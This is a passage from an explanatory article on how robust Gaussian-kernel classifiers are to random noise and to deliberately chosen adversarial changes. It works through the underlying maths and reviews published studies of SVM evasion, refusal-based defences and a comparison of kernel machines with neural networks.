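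k(x + e, xᵢ) = k(x, xᵢ) · exp(−γ‖e‖²) · exp(−2γ⟨e, x − xᵢ⟩).

Suppose the input is an image of 784 pixels, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ = 0.1, and the kernel has γ = 0.02 and therefore a width of 5. The average of ‖e‖² is 784 × 0.01 = 7.84, so the noise vector has a length of about 2.8. The factor exp(−γ‖e‖²) is then about 0.855. It stays between 0.848 and 0.862 for about two-thirds of noise draws, because the squares of 784 independent numbers add up to nearly the same total each time.

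For a training point at distance 10, ⟨e, x − xᵢ⟩ has a standard deviation of 0.1 × 10 = 1. Multiplying this by 2γ gives 0.04, so the last factor typically differs from 1 by about 4%. The noise therefore multiplies all the similarities by about 0.855 and disturbs each by a few percent.

One can also calculate the average similarity exactly. The noise is independent across features, so the average of the product is the product of the averages. For a single feature in which x and xᵢ differ by a, completing the square in the Gaussian integral gives

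E exp(−γ(a + e)²) = (1 + 2γτ²)^(−1/2) · exp(−γa²/(1 + 2γτ²)).

Multiplying over all d features gives

E k(x + e, xᵢ) = (1 + 2γτ²)^(−d/2) · exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²/(1 + 2γτ²)).

The result is another Gaussian kernel, slightly wider and multiplied by a constant. Its squared width is σ² + τ², so in the example the width grows from 5 to 5.001. The constant is 1.0004^(−392), or 0.855.

In *Learning from Noisy Data under Distributional Assumptions*, Cesa-Bianchi, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir correct for this effect when learning from noisy training inputs. Noise widens the kernel on average, so they start with a narrower one, scaled up by a constant, so that its average over the noise equals the kernel they want. Their method needs two independent noisy copies of each input and a known Gaussian noise distribution. The noise must also be small enough relative to the desired kernel's width; otherwise, no kernel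 is narrow enough to start from.

The next table applies the formula to other noise levels, still with 784 pixels and γ = 0.02. The third column gives the constant, the share of the kernel part of the score that remains on average. The last column gives the typical disturbance to the similarity of a training point at distance 10.

| Noise per pixel (τ) | Typical length of noise | Kernel part remaining | Disturbance |
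|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.4 | 96% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 85% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 5.6 | 53% | 8% |
| 0.3 | 8.4 | 24% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 14 | 2% | 20% |

If b = 0, shrinking the score doesn't change the decision by itself, because multiplying by a positive number preserves the sign. With several classes, all the scores shrink by the same factor, so the largest remains the largest. Only the disturbance can change the decision. To a first approximation, it moves the score by a random amount with standard deviation τ‖∇f(x)‖. In the example, the norm bound on the gradient limits this standard deviation to 0.1 × 0.2 × ‖f‖ = 0.02‖f‖.

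### A chosen change of the same length

Someone who chooses the change can put all of its length in the direction that matters. For a training point at distance 10, a change of length 2.8 aimed straight at it makes ⟨e, x − xᵢ⟩ equal to −28, compared with a typical size of 1 for random noise of the same length. In general, random noise of length τ√d has a typical component of only τ along any fixed direction, so a chosen change of the same length can have a component √d times larger. Here d is 784, which gives the factor of 28.

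A classifier with two training points shows the effect on a decision. The kernel again has γ = 0.02, and b is zero. The input is at distance 8 from a training point with weight +1 and at distance 9 from one with weight −1, and the two training points are 10 apart. The similarities are 0.278 and 0.198, so the score is 0.080 and the decision is +1.

The decision depends on which similarity is larger, and before any noise is added, the positive one is 1.4 times the negative one. Random noise with τ = 0.1 typically changes this ratio by about 4%. Reversing the decision would take a deviation of 8.5 standard deviations, which in practice never happens. A deliberately chosen change of length 2.8 can divide the ratio by three, and one of length 0.85 is enough to bring it down to 1. For random noise to reverse the decision even 1% of the time, τ has to rise to 0.37, which gives the noise a length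 of about 10.

### When the constant b decides

The argument changes if the score includes a large constant b, because noise shrinks the kernel part of the score but not b. Suppose the kernel part is 1.0 and b is −0.9, so the score is 0.1 and the decision is +1. Noise with τ = 0.1 reduces the kernel part to about 0.855, which makes the score −0.045 and changes the decision to −1. When b and the kernel part have opposite signs, the decision stays the same at τ = 0.1 only if the kernel part is more than 17% larger than b in magnitude. At τ = 0.3 it has to be about four times as large as b. At τ = 0.5 the kernel part is almost zero, and nearly every input goes to the class that matches the sign of b.

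In the simplest case, the pockets in Fawzi and colleagues' footnote arise from one training point x₁ with weight +1 and b = −0.5. With γ = 0.02, the classifier outputs +1 inside a ball of radius 5.89 around x₁ and −1 everywhere else. For an input at the centre, the boundary is equally far in every direction, so random noise slightly longer than 5.89 always reverses the decision, and a deliberately chosen change must be just as long. The √d gap between these two lengths therefore disappears, even with 784 features.

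An input at distance 6.5 from x₁ lies outside the ball. A change of length 0.61 in the right direction moves it inside, but random noise almost always moves it further from x₁, so in practice no amount of noise reverses the decision. Averaging the tolerated noise over both classes would make no sense, because one of the values is infinite. Reporting accuracy at a stated noise level, separately for each class, would have avoided this problem.

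The same calculation suggests what the blank cells in the digits experiment might contain. Noise of length 0.97, which the linear SVM tolerated, would cut the kernel part of the narrower Gaussian SVM's score to less than 1% of its original size. Unless b was almost exactly zero, b would then decide nearly every case, and the SVM would misclassify most images of one class. So although this SVM was the hardest to fool with a deliberately chosen change, it may well have tolerated less random noise than the linear one, at least for that class.

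### The Gaussian kernel or the number of features?

Much of the tolerance in these examples does not depend on the Gaussian kernel. The classifier with two training points gives each input the label of the nearer one, so its boundary is flat, and a linear classifier with the same boundary would make the same decision on every noisy input. Linear and polynomial kernels do not undergo the general shrinking, because they depend on the noise only through ⟨e, xᵢ⟩, not ‖e‖².

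Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that, for a flat boundary, the error rate under Gaussian noise determines the distance to the boundary, which is the length of the smallest chosen change that causes an error. If noise with standard deviation τ causes an error 1% of the time, the boundary is 2.33τ away, whatever the number of features. With τ = 0.1, that distance is 0.23, while the noise itself is about 0.17 long with three features and 5.54 long with 3,072, the number in a CIFAR-10 photograph.

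The ratio of the random noise that causes 1% errors to the shortest chosen change is therefore √d/2.33, where d is the number of features. This is 12 for 784 features and 24 for 3,072. In Fawzi and colleagues' figures, the linear SVM's ratio is about 12 for digits and 24 for photographs. The quadratic and cubic SVMs have curved boundaries, but their ratios are almost the same, at 10 to 11 for digits and 22 to 24 for photographs. In each case, the number of features accounts for nearly all of the gap between random noise and chosen changes.

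Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extend the result to curved boundaries, provided that the boundary is nearly flat around the point closest to the input, over a region about as large as the noise. They found that the predictions worked well for deep image classifiers. The boundary produced by a wide Gaussian kernel with many training points may also be flat enough, but the boundary of a pocket around a few training points is not.

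They also show that the kind of noise matters. The factor of √d applies when the noise is independent and equally strong in every feature. For other Gaussian noise, the factor depends on how much of the noise lies along the classifier's most sensitive direction. If every pixel of an image brightens or darkens by the same random amount, the noise lies exactly along that direction for the pixel-adding classifier in the example with lines, and is about as harmful as a chosen change. The same alignment would enlarge the term 2⟨e, x − xᵢ⟩ in a Gaussian-kernel classifier. Real disturbances often affect many features together. *The Influence of Image Degradation on Hyperspectral Image Classification*, for instance, models fog, shadow and stripes as well as independent Gaussian noise.

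Classifiers with few features have little protection against random noise. The Landsat image has seven bands, and the square root of 7 is only 2.6, so even independent noise is not much less harmful than a deliberately chosen change of the same length. This may partly explain why all three classifiers did so badly under strong Gaussian noise, though a standard deviation of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1 would also have hidden much of the information in the bands.

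The Gaussian kernel is special in that an equal increase in all squared distances multiplies all similarities by the same factor. The Laplace kernel lacks this property. With a width of 5, noise of length 2.8 reduces a Laplace similarity to about 86% of its original value at distance 5 but only to 93% at distance 10, so nearby training points lose some influence relative to distant ones. The difference is modest, and nobody seems to have tested whether it affects accuracy. The Gaussian kernel may also help indirectly if its flexibility lets the classifier place its boundary further from the data, as it apparently did for the digits. Where the boundary is nearly flat, tolerance for random noise should grow in proportion to that distance.

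Ford and colleagues found that several neural networks also behaved much like flat-boundary classifiers. In one case, noise of length about 31 led a network to mistake a photograph for a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. If the boundary were flat, the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and their attack found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any wrong class found an error at only 0.024, so the agreement was imperfect.

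They also apply a theorem that makes no assumption about the boundary, so it covers every Gaussian-kernel classifier. If a classifier misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an input at τ = 0.1, then at least half of those copies lie within 0.23 of a misclassified input. For the typical noisy copy to be at least 1 away from any misclassified input, the error rate would have to be below about one in 10²³. No experiment with random noise could confirm a rate that low, so a classifier could score perfectly on thousands of noisy inputs and still have errors close to most of them.

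## Can small chosen changes fool them?

Small chosen changes can fool Gaussian-kernel classifiers. Random noise almost never moves an input to the nearest error, but an attacker can use the gradient to choose the direction of the change, and the Gaussian kernel's gradient is easy to compute at every input. The kernel also helps the defender, because all the similarities are close to zero far from the training data. The classifier can therefore treat a weak score as a sign that the input is unfamiliar and reject it. Several groups have built defences on this idea, but some early tests used attacks that did not take the rejection into account.

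### Lowering the score step by step

Suppose a positive score means "malicious", a negative score means "legitimate", and an attacker wants a malicious input to pass as legitimate. The attacker computes the gradient ∇f(x), moves the input a short distance in the opposite direction, and repeats from the new position. If a step takes the input outside the budget, the attacker moves it back to the nearest point within the budget.

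In the toy classifier with σ = 1 and training points at (0, 0) and (2, 2), the input (0.5, 0.5) has a score of 0.67 and a gradient of (−0.55, −0.55). Steps of length 0.2 against the gradient move the input towards (2, 2) and lower the score to 0.50, 0.31, 0.11 and then −0.10, so the fourth step changes the decision.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues described this attack in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (a 2013 conference paper, put online in 2017). They advise the attacker to continue past the boundary, because a slight change to the threshold could let the defender catch an input that has barely crossed it. The descent can also get stuck. Moving away from the malicious training points lowers the score only until all the similarities are close to zero, which leaves the score close to the constant b. If b is positive, the input still counts as malicious, and the gradient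 is now too small to guide further changes. To address this, they add a "mimicry" term that pulls the input towards known legitimate examples. *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (Han and Rubinstein, 2017) examines the method's limits.

### Malicious PDF files

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on SVMs that detect malicious PDF files from the keywords in their internal structure. They used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files and averaged the results over five random splits into equal training and test sets. Each input consisted of about 100 keyword counts, each capped at 100. Removing an object from a PDF can break the file, but adding one is easy, so the attacker could only add keywords, up to a maximum of 50. People may be able to see such a change, as long as the malicious code still works.

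At the detection threshold used, 0.5% of harmless files raised a false alarm. Before the attack, the SVMs classified almost all the test files correctly. With a linear kernel, adding 5 to 10 keywords was nearly always enough to get a malicious file through, whatever the penalty on the weights. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so the attacker keeps adding the keyword with the most favourable weight (usually "/Linearized") until its count reaches the cap.

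The Gaussian-kernel SVM was harder to evade than the linear one, but it also missed more malicious files as the attacker was allowed more changes. Biggio and colleagues describe the two SVMs as behaving similarly, with the Gaussian one more secure, but they report the miss rates only as curves. The Gaussian SVM was more secure partly because some attacks got stuck. Adding the mimicry term to the attack made evasion significantly more likely for the SVM with γ = 1. It made evading the linear SVM less likely because it led the attacker along a less direct path.

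The attacker does not need to know the classifier. In another version of the test, the attacker collected 100 files, recorded how the target SVM labelled them, trained a substitute SVM on those labels and attacked the substitute. The resulting files evaded the target only slightly less often than when the attacker knew the classifier. Biggio and colleagues reported in their 2014 chapter that the mimicry term did not significantly improve this version of the attack against the Gaussian kernel.

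*Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, describes later tests in which the results depended heavily on the method of attack. Attackers who used rules of thumb to make malicious files resemble harmless ones usually evaded tree-based classifiers but not Gaussian-kernel SVMs. Others who ran a gradient-based attack directly against an ensemble of SVMs evaded it completely.

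Biggio and colleagues suggest making the classifier enclose the legitimate training examples tightly and treat everything else as malicious. An attacker would then have to imitate legitimate files closely, which may be impossible if the file must also contain working malicious code. This would probably cause more false alarms.

### The smallest change that alters a decision

Instead of fixing a budget, one can look for the shortest perturbation that works. Su and Li (2022), in *An Efficient Method for Sample Adversarial Perturbations against Nonlinear Support Vector Machines*, do this by turning the search into a system of equations. For an input x with a positive score, they look for the shortest perturbation r that brings the score down to −m, where m is a tiny margin that ensures the decision really changes. By the standard theory of constrained optimisation, the solution must satisfy

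2r + μ∇f(x + r) = 0 and f(x + r) = −m

for some positive number μ. The first equation means that the perturbation runs exactly opposite to the gradient at its end point, so it meets the decision boundary at a right angle. In the toy classifier, r = (0.5, 0.5) takes the input to (1, 1), where the gradient is (−0.74, −0.74), and the equation holds with μ = 1.36. With d features there are d + 1 equations and d + 1 unknowns, which standard software can solve.

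Su and Li measured the fooling rate, the share of images whose classification changed. For Gaussian-kernel SVMs, it reached 100% on 366 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1 and on 4,038 CIFAR-10 photographs of dogs and trucks. The required margins were only about 10⁻⁶ for the digits and 10⁻⁵ for the photographs. Su and Li write the margin m as ε, so their plots of fooling rate against ε do not show how the rate depends on the size of the change.

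Su and Li set no limit on the length of the perturbation r, so their 100% fooling rate shows that the solver works but does not show that these SVMs are fragile. Their proof that a solution always exists replaces the input with a training image of the other class, which is about as large a change as one could make. They do not report how long the perturbations were, although they print several altered photographs that look essentially the same as the originals. The equations can also hold at points other than the closest misclassified one, so some perturbations may have been longer than necessary. Fawzi and colleagues' averages for Gaussian-kernel SVMs are more informative about typical lengths.

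Vidnerová (2018), in *Adversarial examples*, reports a search that uses no gradients, so flat regions of the score cannot stop it the way they can stop a gradient-based attack. It keeps a population of 50 candidate images and improves them over 10,000 generations by random mutation and recombination, favouring candidates that resemble the original but receive a chosen wrong label. Trying all nine wrong labels for one image of each digit gives 90 attempts per classifier. The search succeeded 43 times against a Gaussian-kernel SVM, 43 times against a linear SVM, and 50 times against each of two polynomial SVMs. The test used only ten images and set no fixed limit on how much an image could change, but it shows no advantage of the Gaussian kernel over the linear one.

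### The linearity argument

In their influential paper *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argue that classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations because they behave too linearly. The score of a linear classifier is w·x, so a perturbation δ changes it by w·δ. If no feature may change by more than ε, an attacker can change the score most by moving every feature by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The score then changes by εmd, where d is the number of features and m is the average absolute value of their weights.

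This total change in the score grows with the number of features, even though no single feature changes by more than ε. For a 784-pixel image with weights of size 0.05, changing each pixel by 0.1 in the right direction moves the score by 3.9. Changing each pixel by 0.1 up or down at random typically moves it by only 0.14, which is 28 times less. This is the same ratio as between chosen changes and random noise of equal length.

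The argument leads to the fast gradient sign method, an attack that needs very little computation and can be applied to any classifier with a gradient. The attacker computes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input, then changes every feature by ε in the direction that raises the loss, in a single step. This is the best possible attack on a two-class linear classifier, but it only approximates the best attack on a classifier whose gradient changes as the input changes.

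A Gaussian unit, like the Gaussian kernel, responds strongly only to inputs near its centre. A linear unit's output keeps growing as the input moves further in the right direction, so its most confident outputs can be for inputs unlike anything in the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected networks of Gaussian units to resist adversarial perturbations.

### Frequent errors with low confidence

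To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a shallow network on MNIST with one Gaussian-shaped unit per digit. Each unit outputs a confidence between 0 and 1 based on the image's distance from the unit's centre, and learns how much each direction counts towards that distance. With only ten centres, the network is much simpler than an SVM, which may use thousands of training points as centres. The table compares it with a linear classifier (softmax regression) and a deep network of nearly linear pieces (a maxout network), all attacked with the fast gradient sign method at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25.

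| Classifier | Error under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Gaussian units | 55.4% | 1.2% |

On clean test images, the Gaussian network's average confidence was 60.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues call such networks "naturally immune" to adversarial perturbations, meaning that their confidence is low whenever an attack succeeds. This is an unusual sense of "immune", since the network still misclassified more than half of the attacked images. If it must always give an answer, its robust accuracy at this perturbation size is at most 44.6%, and a stronger attack could lower it further. The attack was also not designed to raise the network's confidence in its wrong answers, so the 1.2% confidence measured on them does not show how high an attack with that aim could push it.

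They also fed the classifiers 10,000 images of pure Gaussian noise and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 0.5. The error rate was 59.8% for softmax regression and 0% for the Gaussian network. Images of pure noise lie far from every centre, so the network's 0% follows almost directly from the shape of its units. The test doesn't measure how well the network recognises a digit with noise added, because a network that never gave a confident answer would also score 0%.

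Goodfellow and colleagues say that networks of Gaussian units generalise poorly because the units are not invariant to significant changes in the input. They also tried deeper networks with Gaussian-like units, but every model that resisted adversarial perturbations had a high error rate on its training data.

Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that the Gaussian network's behaviour has "a strong linear component". They took perturbed images that had fooled the maxout network and gave them to the Gaussian network and to softmax regression. When the Gaussian network also misclassified an image, it chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 54.3% of the time, compared with 84.6% for softmax regression. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the nine other digits, they would agree about 11% of the time.

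### Refusing to answer

Low confidence protects a system only if the system acts on it, such as by refusing to answer or passing the input to a person. For example, a variant of the toy classifier could score each class by the input's similarity to that class's training point, (0, 0) or (2, 2), with σ = 1, and refuse to answer whenever the larger score is below 0.5. It would then answer only for inputs within 1.18 of a training point.

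For the input (0.5, 0.5), a change of length 0.71 used to alter the decision but now leads to a refusal. To get the wrong answer, an attacker needs a change of length 0.94, a third longer, at which the second class's score reaches 0.5. However, a change of only 0.47 now makes the classifier refuse an input that it used to classify correctly. A stricter threshold of 0.9 would require an even longer attack, but the classifier would then refuse the unaltered input too.

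In *Deep Networks with RBF Layers to Prevent Adversarial Examples* (2018), Vidnerová and Neruda added a layer of Gaussian units to the output of two trained neural networks, one with two fully connected hidden layers and one convolutional, and briefly retrained each combination. They repeated this 30 times on MNIST and attacked the resulting networks with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.3. The parameter β sets the initial width of the Gaussian units.

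| Added layer | Plain: clean | Plain: attacked | Convolutional: clean | Convolutional: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 2.0% | 99.0% | 8.5% |
| Gaussian, β = 0.01 | 97.6% | 2.6% | 98.4% | 15.6% |
| Gaussian, β = 1 | 98.2% | 81.8% | 98.8% | 57.1% |
| Gaussian, β = 2 | 98.2% | 89.2% | 98.9% | 74.6% |
| Gaussian, β = 10 | 80.9% | 21.5% | 97.9% | 64.7% |

With a well-chosen width, the extra layer barely reduced accuracy on clean images and greatly increased accuracy under attack. But even at β = 2, results varied between runs, and the worst convolutional network got only 53.1% of the attacked images right.

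These gains probably overstate the networks' robustness. In Vidnerová's figures, doubling the attack budget ε from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the accuracy of the plain network with Gaussian units only from 90.1% to 88.3%. At ε = 0.4, an attacker can turn every black pixel into 0.4 and every white one into 0.6, which leaves a fifth of the original contrast. At ε = 0.5, the attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier could get much more than a tenth of the digits right. Such a small drop in accuracy as ε approaches 0.5 suggests that a single gradient step missed changes that would have fooled the network.

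Vidnerová also tested a rule that makes the network answer "I don't know" if its largest output is below 0.75. The table gives the results for the convolutional network.

| Network and images | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, clean | 98.2% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Original, attacked | 11.5% | 47.2% | 41.3% |
| With Gaussian units, clean | 95.4% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| With Gaussian units, attacked | 1.3% | 92.5% | 6.2% |

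The rule removed most of the wrong answers and nearly all of the right ones. This is acceptable for a system that can pass difficult cases to a person, but an attacker who only wants to disable the system has succeeded on more than 90% of the images. Raising the threshold to 0.9 cut wrong answers under attack to 1.7% but raised refusals of clean images to 10.6%. The fast gradient sign method does not account for the threshold. It raises the loss on the correct digit, which makes the network less sure of that digit but not necessarily confident in another.

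Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018), in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, trained a convolutional network to place each digit's images close together in a ten-dimensional space. Their classifier chooses the nearest class, but refuses to classify the image if even that class is farther away than a threshold. They set the threshold to give either 98% or 95% accuracy on clean MNIST images, counting refusals as errors. In the attack experiments, they measured distance as the sum of absolute differences, so the units had a sharp peak, like the Laplace kernel, instead of the Gaussian's flat top.

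They attacked the first 100 test images with standard software at its default settings and counted an attack as successful only if the classifier did not refuse. Untargeted attacks, which accept any change of label, mostly failed because they ended in a refusal. This is weak evidence of robustness, because an untargeted attack can stop as soon as it reaches the refusal zone, like the attacker in the toy example who goes no further than the old boundary. A targeted attack has to end in a particular wrong digit, so it must get past the refusal rule.

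Targeted attacks gave mixed results. With the 98% threshold and ordinary training, an attack that takes repeated gradient-sign steps could make the kernel model output an average of 3.9 of the nine wrong digits per image, compared with 1.0 for an ordinary convolutional network. But the successful changes had an average ℓ2 length of 4.9, compared with 1.4 for the convolutional network. When Habib Zadeh and colleagues added noise to the training images and used the stricter threshold, the same attack almost never succeeded.

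A stronger targeted attack, based on the L-BFGS optimisation method, could still often find a successful change. With noisy training images and the 98% threshold, these changes had an average length of 3.2, compared with 2.1 for the ordinary network trained on the same noise. Some of the altered images had begun to look like the target digit, and a person might have misread them too. With refusal, the attacker therefore needed changes about 1.5 times as long, a much smaller increase than the untargeted attacks suggested.

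### Attacks that account for the refusal

Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*, designed an attack to get past a classifier that can refuse to label an input. The attack lowers the score of the correct class and raises the highest score among the wrong classes, excluding refusal. It uses the full amount of change allowed to make the wrong answer as confident as possible, whereas many attacks stop at the decision boundary. The researchers warn that tests using attacks not designed for the defence give overly optimistic results, because those attacks tend to produce inputs that the classifier refuses.

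Sotgiu and colleagues tested two defences that use Gaussian-kernel SVMs. The earlier one, Neural Reject, trains an SVM on the outputs of a neural network's last hidden layer and refuses an input if every class's score is too low. *FADER* (2020), which describes the same defence, attributes its ability to refuse to the Gaussian kernel, since inputs far from the support vectors get low scores. The second defence, which Sotgiu and colleagues proposed, trains one SVM on each of three layers and uses a fourth to combine their scores. They set both defences to refuse 10% of clean images and attacked 1,000 test images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10 in each of five runs, counting a refusal as a success for the defence.

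When the changes were small, both defences rejected more images as the permitted change grew, as intended. With larger changes they failed, because the SVMs could no longer distinguish the altered images from training images of other classes. Both still did better than the same neural network without a defence, and the three-layer version did slightly better than Neural Reject.

The SVMs in these defences compare hidden-layer outputs, not images. An attacker can keep a change small in pixels and still move the image a long way in the space where the SVM measures distance, even into the middle of another class's training examples. The limits on the gradient of a Gaussian-kernel score apply to that space, so they don't restrict how much the earlier layers magnify a change. An SVM applied directly to the pixels doesn't have this particular problem. No later study seems to have tested Vidnerová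 and Neruda's networks, or Habib Zadeh and colleagues', with an attack designed to get past their refusal rules.

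## Are they harder to fool than neural networks?

Small, deliberately chosen changes to an input can fool both Gaussian-kernel classifiers and neural networks, and two studies reached opposite conclusions about whether kernel classifiers are harder to fool. Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings*, a master's thesis at MIT, found that the two are "non-robust in similar ways". In 2026, Yadav and colleagues concluded that kernel machines are "natively more robust", meaning without special training against attacks. Their detailed results partly support both conclusions, because a Gaussian-kernel classifier's robustness depends heavily on how it is trained.

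Wang studied linear and kernel classifiers because they are simpler than deep networks and might help explain adversarial examples in general. In the theoretical part of the thesis, Wang found evidence that ordinary accuracy and robust accuracy are more likely than not to be misaligned. Wang concluded that people who want a robust classifier should aim for robustness explicitly, either by choosing a suitable family of models or by training for robust accuracy. Yadav and colleagues describe the thesis as a test of SVMs with linear and Gaussian kernels.

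### The 2026 comparison

Yadav and colleagues ran their main comparison on three sets of small greyscale images, each with ten classes: FashionMNIST (clothing), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (handwritten digits). They ran smaller tests on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and three tabular datasets.

The kernel methods were SVMs, kernel ridge regression and kernel logistic regression, each trained with a Gaussian and with a Laplace kernel. The neural networks were a fully connected network, a small convolutional network called LeNet and a much larger one called WideResNet. Some networks were also trained adversarially, that is, on images that an attack had altered to fool the network.

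For each kind of model, they tried many settings and kept the version with the highest accuracy on unaltered validation images, so they did not pick any model for its robustness. For ridge regression and the SVM, they tuned the kernel width and the penalty. For logistic regression, they tuned the kernel width and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

The two main attacks follow the gradient step by step, much as Biggio and colleagues' attack does. One takes 100 steps, each a tenth of the budget, and the other adapts its step size. The ℓ∞ budgets go up to 55/255. Image files usually store brightness in 256 levels, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every pixel's brightness by up to 8 levels. The next table gives the percentage of FashionMNIST images that each classifier got right.

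| Classifier | No attack | ε = 1/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 93.6 | 77.6 | 0.0 |
| LeNet | 90.5 | 84.0 | 26.9 |
| Gaussian SVM | 89.6 | 86.3 | 50.7 |
| Gaussian logistic regression | 87.0 | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Laplace SVM | 90.0 | 88.4 | 69.1 |
| Laplace ridge regression | 90.3 | 88.6 | 66.3 |
| Laplace logistic regression | 88.2 | 86.6 | 73.0 |

The networks are more accurate on unaltered images, but a change of one brightness level per pixel makes every kernel machine in the table more accurate than the networks. At 8/255, the Gaussian SVM classifies almost twice as many images correctly as LeNet, and the WideResNet gets almost none right. Yadav and colleagues included the WideResNet to check whether LeNet was too small for a fair test, and conclude that size does not explain the gap.

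KMNIST gives a less favourable picture.

| Classifier | No attack | ε = 8/255 | ε = 20/255 | ε = 40/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 98.6 | 95.0 | 30.7 | 0.1 |
| LeNet | 95.5 | 87.3 | 57.6 | 4.1 |
| Gaussian SVM | 93.1 | 83.0 | 49.5 | 3.9 |
| Laplace SVM | 90.5 | 82.9 | 60.4 | 11.4 |
| Laplace ridge regression | 92.6 | 86.7 | 69.5 | 13.5 |
| Laplace logistic regression | 92.3 | 85.1 | 62.6 | 12.5 |

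At a budget of 8/255, both networks beat all four of these kernel machines. The Laplace machines overtake LeNet by 20/255, but the Gaussian SVM stays behind LeNet at every budget up to 40/255. A reader who saw only the LeNet and Gaussian SVM rows would probably agree with Wang.

### One kernel, three losses

The study's most striking result is that Gaussian kernel logistic regression still classifies 73.4% of KMNIST images correctly at a budget of 40/255. The next table compares this result with those for the other losses and the Laplace kernel at the same budget.

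| Loss | Gaussian kernel | Laplace kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 73.4% | 12.5% |
| Squared error (ridge) | 12.5% | 13.5% |
| Hinge (SVM) | 16.2% or 3.9% | 11.4% |

Yadav and colleagues report the Gaussian SVM's accuracy as 16.2% in their text and 3.9% in a table that compares attacks. Either way, accuracy with the same Gaussian kernel ranges from 73.4% to about 16% or less, depending on the training method. It therefore makes little sense to ask how robust "the Gaussian kernel" is without naming the loss and the settings.

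The logistic loss cannot be the whole explanation, because with the Laplace kernel it does no better than squared error on KMNIST. But it helps the Laplace kernel on FashionMNIST, where at 40/255 the classifier keeps 30.6% with the logistic loss, 4.5% with the hinge loss and 3.2% with squared error. Each classifier also has its own tuned width, so the loss is not the only difference between them.

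### How fair is the comparison?

On KMNIST at 40/255, an adversarially trained LeNet kept 28.0% and an adversarially trained fully connected network kept 20.1%, while Gaussian logistic regression kept 73.4%. But Yadav and colleagues had trained these networks against changes of only up to 16/255, so the test changes were up to 2.5 times as large as any in training. A network trained at 40/255 might have done much better on this test, although it might also have lost more accuracy on unaltered images.

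They also searched for the smallest change that fools each classifier, using several hundred images from each dataset, so this test does not depend on a single attack budget. On KMNIST, the median change needed to fool kernel logistic regression was nearly twice as large as for the adversarially trained networks. Kernel logistic regression also required larger changes on FashionMNIST and QMNIST. This is better evidence than accuracy at 40/255, but the test used the same networks, so the choice of training budget still affects the results.

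Gaussian logistic regression is also less accurate than LeNet on unaltered FashionMNIST images, with 87.0% right compared with 90.5%, but at 8/255 it leads by 72.3% to 26.9%. It therefore has higher overall accuracy if an attacker alters more than about 7% of the images. For Laplace ridge regression, which is almost as accurate as LeNet on unaltered images, that threshold is below 1%. So on this dataset kernel machines can be more robust than LeNet without being much less accurate on unaltered images. The FashionMNIST search for smallest changes used only images that all the models had classified correctly, so lower accuracy on unaltered images cannot explain that result either.

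A more technical concern is that every attack on the images tried to raise the same loss, the cross-entropy, which extends the logistic loss to several classes. The attack first turns the scores into probabilities pₖ with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of the class's score. It then follows the direction

Σ (pₖ − yₖ) ∇fₖ(x),

where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. How hard the attack pushes each wrong class up therefore depends on that class's probability.

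Suppose a network gives the correct class a score of 15, its closest rival 10 and the other eight classes 0. The attack then puts more than 99.9% of its upward push on the rival, which helps the attacker because only one wrong class has to overtake the correct one. Ridge regression typically learns scores close to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.23 for the correct class and 0.085 for each of the others, so the attack pushes all nine wrong classes up equally. Even when a rival's score has risen to 0.5 and the correct class's has fallen to 0.5, the rival gets less than twice the push of any other wrong class.

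The same attack may therefore be weaker against ridge regression than against a network. An attack that directly raised the score of the strongest wrong class relative to the correct class would avoid this problem. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed for networks may make kernel machines look more robust than they are, but they consider this unlikely because kernel machines should have smooth losses that are easy to maximize. They also ran a black-box attack, which estimates the gradient from the classifier's outputs, but it also used cross-entropy and so could have the same weakness.

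The problem disappears with only two classes, because the attack direction is then always the gradient of the gap between the two scores, whatever their size. Yadav and colleagues tested all 45 pairs of classes in each of the three main datasets, and kernel machines beat the networks on most pairs at larger attack budgets. At 20/255, Gaussian logistic regression was 70.3 percentage points more accurate than the fully connected network at telling T-shirts from bags. The choice of attack loss could therefore inflate the ten-class results, but it cannot account for the whole advantage.

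### Colour photographs and tabular data

The advantage shrinks on harder images. On CIFAR-10, Yadav and colleagues tested five pairs of classes, such as deer and trucks. Kernel machines beat the fully connected network on four of the five pairs, by at most 4 percentage points. LeNet matched them under ℓ2 attacks and did better under ℓ∞ attacks. On SVHN, Laplace ridge regression was about as robust as the fully connected network.

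Fawzi and colleagues found a similar difference between digits and photographs. On photographs, small changes fooled even their best Gaussian-kernel SVM. Any kernel that compares raw pixels depends on the straight-line distance between images. That distance is a reasonable guide to whether two centred drawings show the same character, but two photographs of deer can differ in almost every pixel because of the background, pose or light.

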